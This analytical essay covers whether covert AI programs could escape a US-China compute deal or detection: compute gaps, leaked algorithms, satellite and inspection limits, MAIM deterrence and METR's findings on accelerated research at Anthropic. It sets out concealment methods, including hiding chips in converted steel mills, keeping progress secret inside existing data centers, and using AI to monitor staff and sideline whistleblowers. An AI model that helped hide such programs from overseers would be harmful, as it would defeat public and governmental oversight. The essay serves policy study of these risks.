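With H100s, the program would need around 500 megawatts, enough to fill five sites of the largest size Koopmanschap and Barten consider. With chips as efficient as those projected for Omaha in 2028, it would need about 100 megawatts, so one large building or ten smaller ones might be enough.

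Compared with everyone else in the scenario, though, the project would be tiny. The rest of the world would have 400 times as much compute, and about half of that would go to AI research and development:

100 million ÷ 500,000 = 200

This 200-fold gap is the main reason the scenario gives for expecting the project to progress slowly. Its main concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research by Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make such an explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8.

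Larsen gives this estimate only for a tenfold cut. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, the slowdown for a 200-fold gap would be:

6^(log₁₀ 200) = about 62

With the ends of his range instead, a year of progress at the frontier would take the covert project between 18 and 120 years. The paper's own forecast is shorter. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of that forecast, a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

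One probable reason for the difference is that everyone else's research is public in the scenario, so a covert project would not have to make all its own discoveries.

### If algorithms leak

A covert project can immediately use a published training method, but it cannot copy chips. Plan A therefore aims to slow the search for better methods and to make most progress come from adding compute, which inspectors can count.

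The importance of this choice is clear from how long a hidden project would take to close the 200-fold gap through better methods alone. Suppose it keeps its 500,000 H100-equivalents and obtains every improvement in algorithmic efficiency as soon as anyone finds it. The time it needs to match the effective compute that the rest of the world's researchers had at the start is:

years = log(200) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

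| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to close a 200-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 13 |
| 2× | 7.6 |
| 3× | 4.8 |
| 10× | 2.3 |

A wait of more than a decade is plausible only if the deal slows algorithmic progress to about 1.7-fold a year or less. At Epoch AI's best guess for the current rate, tenfold a year, the project would catch up with the 2029 level in a little over two years. The rest of the world would be further ahead by then, but the project could still be dangerous if the 2029 level was already dangerous. In the scenario's branch where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives only about a year after the deal would have taken full effect.

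The table probably makes catching up look too easy. It assumes that new methods work equally well for small and large projects, although some of the best ones seem to need scale. According to the scenario, some improvements are also hard to pass on, such as large collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning and software tailored to particular chips. A project that has to adapt everything to older or mixed hardware would fall further behind.

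Stolen weights would be more serious than leaked methods. A project that copied a finished frontier model could skip the training and use its chips to run the model. The scenario assumes companies quickly become confident they can prevent such theft, so the countries can resume building better models in January 2030. Larsen lists that assumption among the open questions, along with how much a project could learn by training on the outputs of other people's models.

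How much a hidden stock of chips matters also depends on how much compute everyone else is allowed to use. Larsen is interested in a version of the plan that would limit compute instead of algorithms, partly because it would be easier to enforce. But if such a deal held the world to 20 million H100-equivalents, with half of them used for research, a project that had hidden 500,000 would face a 20-fold gap instead of a 200-fold one. If a deal stopped frontier development altogether, even 100,000 hidden chips might eventually give their owner a lead.

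### Disputed assumptions

The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent applies only if the deal exists. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the two countries would agree to it. He thinks Washington would probably reject Plan A because it gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a clear American lead as a way of holding China back. Inspections can show whether each side is keeping its promises, but they can't resolve this disagreement over who should be ahead.

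If Friedman is right, the estimate is of little use for judging how much China or anyone else could hide today. Without a deal, no foreign inspectors would visit Chinese data centers, and China could keep adding chips to a secret project for as long as it liked, as could the United States.

The smuggling of Nvidia chips gives some idea of what happens without such a deal. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, which is about 3.3 percent of the 20.2 million sold worldwide and roughly a third of all the compute in China. Even its low estimate of 290,000 is 1.4 percent of worldwide sales, the top of the range in the AI 2040 supplement.

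This comparison is unfair to the supplement in some ways. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, most of whom were probably not part of any secret state program, and Chinese vendors sold them fairly openly. Under the deal, a hidden project would have to gather its chips while inspectors from both countries searched for them. But the smuggling took place while the United States was trying to enforce export controls, so the supplement's low figures rely heavily on the assumption that enforcement would be much better.

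They also depend on when the diversion starts. The supplement assumes China has one year to prepare, but a government that expected a deal could begin earlier. The date of the deal matters too. The authors want a deal soon because a covert project would be much more dangerous if an intelligence explosion had already begun, since the project might then need only a little more progress to reach superintelligence.

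Some readers of the scenario worry less about chips than about research. If scientists are free to publish, one of them might discover a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and the size of a hidden project would then hardly matter. One reply is that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that companies would have less incentive to search for breakthroughs if they had to share them. Another reader, who largely agrees with the plan, estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is correct, such a breakthrough is unlikely, but nobody has measured the share well enough to rule one out.

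Another objection is that the hidden project might be weaker than the scenario assumes. One reader suggested that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed more than a decade would have to replace its entire stock at least twice while inspectors tracked every new chip. It could make its chips last longer by running them less, but that would slow its research.

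Larsen writes that many of the authors had different intuitions about covert projects while they were working on the scenario and that they still have "substantial uncertainty." He thinks further work could improve the estimate considerably. Much of the team's uncertainty about how much having less compute would slow an intelligence explosion comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now. The catch-up times in the table also depend most on that rate.

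## Whether a secret program could avoid warning

A hidden program is much less dangerous if rivals learn about it in time to respond. Many people who study AI and national security expect that they would. Their view depends on four premises:

1. Frontier capability requires very large amounts of compute.
2. Nobody can hide compute on that scale.
3. Observers will interpret what they see correctly.
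4. They will do so in time to act.

If all four are true, no secret program can reach the frontier without warning. If each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The chance of warning is somewhat higher, because an insider could still expose a program that satellites missed.

### The main positions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and knowing this should discourage the attempt. The rivals would start with spying, then covertly disrupt training, then openly attack cooling or power systems with malware. As a last resort, they could fire missiles at data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the great powers are already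 in this position. They also expect that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in the American desert would be "easily observed by satellite," which matters because MAIM deters only if each side can see what the other is doing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also think such a project would be visible, and call secrecy "likely impossible given the scale required." They conclude that nobody should race to build superintelligence. In their view, a state that tried would risk war unless its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know how close it was to succeeding, or expected to win the race themselves.

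In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers MAIM a useful starting point but expects states to miss real advances and mistake ordinary activity for threats. The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company could let AI systems take over its research and reach superintelligence before the public noticed, and rates this as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning."

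| | Needs very large compute | Compute can't be hidden | Observers interpret it correctly | In time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, with spying and inspections | Yes |
| Katzke and Futerman | Yes, with current methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arnold | Doubtful | Not his main concern | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful | Doubtful |

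### How much compute the frontier needs

Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument that compute is important on a comparison of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁵ operations. The correlation between training compute and overall benchmark performance was 96.5 percent, so compute accounted for about 93 percent of the variation in scores. But the comparison covers a thousandfold range of compute, and models trained with similar amounts can still differ a lot. The correlation also doesn't establish how much compute a particular capability needs. Published estimates of how fast that amount falls range from about threefold to 60-fold a year.

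Arnold argues that new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data could matter as much as chips and buildings. His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which cost much less to develop than comparable American models. He quotes an account in *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, in which senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

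DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, so it suggests that a follower can catch up cheaply, but not that a small program can take the lead. DeepSeek also published its methods, so if American intelligence failed to give warning, it was mainly because it misinterpreted public information.

Some readers of *The Manhattan Trap* go further than Arnold. One argued that a few hundred of a country's smartest people and a few thousand chips would be enough for frontier work. At Parshall's rate, 5,000 H100s could repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's in about two months, but a run of 10²⁷ operations would take eight years. With 2026 methods, such a program could do much better than GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but it would still be far behind developers with the same methods and hundreds of times as many chips.

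Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that distributed training or much better algorithms could make control harder. The disagreement is partly about what outsiders fear. If the danger is that a secret program gets ahead of everyone else, the program needs about as much compute as its largest rivals. But if the danger is that it reaches some fixed level of capability, the compute required shrinks every year, and eventually a small site will be enough.

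### Whether anyone could hide that much compute

Satellites would probably find a new 100-megawatt site, but a careful owner might hide a 10-megawatt one. The same readers suggested that China could convert a steel mill. The substation and power lines would already be in place, and there would be no new building to see.

A small AI program would be easier to hide at a steel mill than a large one. Five thousand H100s need about 5 megawatts, or 3 percent of what a 150-megawatt mill uses, so the mill could keep making steel. A program with 100,000 H100s would take two-thirds of the mill's power. Steel output would presumably fall sharply, and the site would need much more cooling equipment. In either case, the owner would have to obtain the chips without leaving a record.

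Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that burying a large project would protect it. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. If an ordinary site takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten, and in that time a rival could notice the digging or sabotage the work. But their estimate is for the world's largest supercomputer, buried deep enough to survive missiles. A smaller site that only had to stay hidden would be easier to build.

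A state might also leave the compute in plain sight, in a well-known cloud company's building, and hide only what it is for.

### Interpreting the evidence

Arnold gives an example of a false alarm in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. American officials then sabotage the project, and China retaliates. In his example of a missed program, American spies fail to learn that China has started using a powerful new model architecture.

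He expects both mistakes to be more likely because there are so many developers. At least a dozen American laboratories were building frontier models when he wrote, some at several sites, and spies would have to follow all of them. A state could also spread false reports that its program was doing badly.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian work because it would need the largest data centers. That claim is harder to defend now that commercial companies own the largest known sites and use the same kinds of chips both to serve customers and to train models.

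Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose two solutions, espionage and inspection. They think a single undiscovered flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Inspections would be in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly overhead. Eventually an AI inspector might read a site's code and report only whether the site was building a dangerous model.

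Arnold replies that this last technology doesn't exist yet and might come too late. Espionage has its own problem, because a spy who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal the methods for getting there. Each side therefore has a strong reason to keep the other's spies out, even if both would be safer with more openness.

### How accurate observers have to be

Katzke and Futerman don't think observation has to be perfect. They model the choice between two states as a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table has the last two figures the other way round, which contradicts their description.) If p is the chance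 that the rival is holding back, then holding back is the better choice when:

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

This is true when p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. A state could be almost 90 percent sure that its rival was cheating and still do better by holding back.

The figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning the race alone. If a state valued that at 9, it would have to be more than 50 percent sure of its rival's restraint to hold back. At more than 10, it would race whatever the evidence. So governments can tolerate poor evidence of a rival's restraint if they fear losing control of superintelligence, but not if they expect to control it and dominate others.

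Errors do more harm when deterrence relies on sabotage. Suppose failing to stop a real program would be ten times as bad for a state as attacking an innocent one. If an attack would certainly work, the state should attack whenever the chance that the program is real exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A single insider report could be enough, since in the earlier example one such report raised an analyst's estimate from 5 to 14 percent. Most attacks at that level of confidence would hit innocent sites.

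Arnold also worries that each side would expect the other to reason this way. A state that thought its rival was about to attack might attack first, even if neither had a dangerous project.

### Acting in time

Construction gives the earliest warning, up to about two years before a building is fully running. But much of that time may have passed before outsiders agree on what the site is for. Even then, they may misjudge the program's progress, as the CIA did with the first Soviet bomb.

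AI research could also speed up if AI systems did all of it without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion." In their illustration, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast overall, a decade of development would take a year. Faster progress shortens the time outsiders have:

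time left = years of normal progress remaining ÷ speed-up

If they recognize the program when it is three years from a dangerous capability at the normal pace, a twofold speed-up leaves them 18 months, and a tenfold speed-up leaves them less than four months.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to act before a project nears completion and to make clear in advance how they would respond. Arnold doubts that spying and inspections could keep up with a sudden breakthrough, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested might take only minutes, hours or days. Arnold, too, wants states to agree on thresholds for action. Thresholds would save time on debate, but they help only if outsiders can tell when a program crosses them.

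### Rapid progress inside existing buildings

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a company would do most of its construction before the intelligence explosion began. After that, it would change how it used its chips. A data center that serves weak models to the public looks much like one that runs powerful AI researchers for the company, so the last stage might add no new physical signs. That stage might also take only a few months, which would leave the public little time to notice anything else.

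Using AI systems as researchers could also make secrecy easier. A company can monitor everything they write, erase their memories and keep them from leaving, which isn't practical with human employees. The essay suggests that a very small team could direct thousands of these systems while the company moved other staff to unrelated projects. The company could then use AI to monitor the remaining employees' computers and keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work.

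The simple model of leaks gives an idea of how much it helps if fewer people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a year. The secret then has a 61 percent chance of lasting six months if 1,000 people know it, and about a 98 percent chance if 50 do.

An employee who did speak out might not persuade anyone, because people already exaggerate what AI can do. One reader of the essay thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as the models' research logs or internal correspondence. Another pointed out that a company could spread false leaks so that people would ignore a real one.

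The essay lists several good objections to this scenario. A company might need customers to help improve its models and investors to pay for them. The author guesses that the explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, thinks a company could raise the money while selling weaker models, and notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025, though it had one of the world's most popular products. Foreign intelligence might also find out. Another reader argued that if only one or two companies could do this, governments would know which ones to watch.

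Outsiders might also notice that a company had far more chips than its public services needed. They would have to know how many requests the company handled and how much compute each one took. A company could make the comparison harder by serving a small model that needs little compute and keeping most of its chips for research.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Outsiders learned a good deal about such a speed-up in November 2026 from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and benchmark scores. They used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines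 many benchmarks.

METR estimated that since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This may be the most important finding about warning, because an outsider who tracked only the growth of Anthropic's training compute would have missed the acceleration. The essay on secret explosions predicts a stronger version of this effect. METR's finding does not rule out that more compute for experiments or for running AI researchers contributed.

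Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress in capabilities comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If methods normally contribute a share s and the growth of compute stays the same, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve faster by a factor of:

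(1 + s) ÷ s

That factor is 3 if methods contribute half of normal progress and 2.5 if they contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better methods require researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't grow any faster, labor has to speed up by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

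If this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't check this finding.

Other evidence suggests that AI is still far from replacing researchers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR on tasks relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human testers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the models' abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models remain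 weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Deciding what to research also takes judgment, so a company probably can't yet run its research with a few dozen people and thousands of AI systems. For now, many more people could leak the secret than in the essay's scenario.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to begin with the release of reasoning models in 2024, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The cause matters for forecasting because only automated research would be expected to accelerate itself. It matters less for detection because a better training method, like automated research, leaves the buildings unchanged.

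### How late the warning came

Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have seen one jump in an otherwise steady pace. The acceleration was clear from the internal models. Even well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic had already disclosed some of the acceleration in September, when it published an estimate that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of at least 1.5. But its public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that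 version implied a speed-up of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It published this view on November 5, almost four months later. If Anthropic was working at 1.9 times its old speed, it would have made progress in that time that previously took about seven months.

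Outsiders also had an advantage in this case because Anthropic had invited METR in. An earlier review shows the limits of relying on a company's own account. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and asked questions that were too coarse.

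### States and companies

A state and a company have different secrets to keep and different people to keep them from.

| | State program | Company program |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner controls | Grid records, permits and often the press | Its models, research and most staff contracts |
| Who is watching | Foreign intelligence services | Regulators, lenders, utilities and neighbors, as well as foreign spies |
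| Who needs warning first | Rival governments | Its own government |
| What they can do with it | Negotiate, sabotage the program or speed up their own | Inspect, demand documents or regulate |
| Premises most in doubt | That large compute can't be hidden, and that observers will interpret it correctly | That observers will interpret it correctly and in time |

How well a state can hide an AI program depends on its political system. Arnold thinks China has an advantage because it can watch its own people more freely and its AI companies have to help the government on request. American companies had weak security when he wrote, so Chinese spies had an easier job than American ones. But leading Chinese companies have increasingly released their models openly, which lets outsiders study them.

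A democracy's legislature and public also need warning of a state program. Katzke and Futerman fear that the few people controlling a superintelligence would gain decisive power over everyone else in their own country, and that a race would leave no time for public oversight. Foreign spies might learn of such a program before most elected officials did.

A company has less to hide physically, because it can build its data centers in the open and lawfully keep its best models to itself. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons why it might still want to hide rapid progress. The news could prompt competitors to speed up, attract thieves from other countries, or lead the government to shut the company down or take it over.

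Governments have more options with a company than with a foreign state. Mowshowitz repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should read METR's full report. They now have only the public version, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers go faster.
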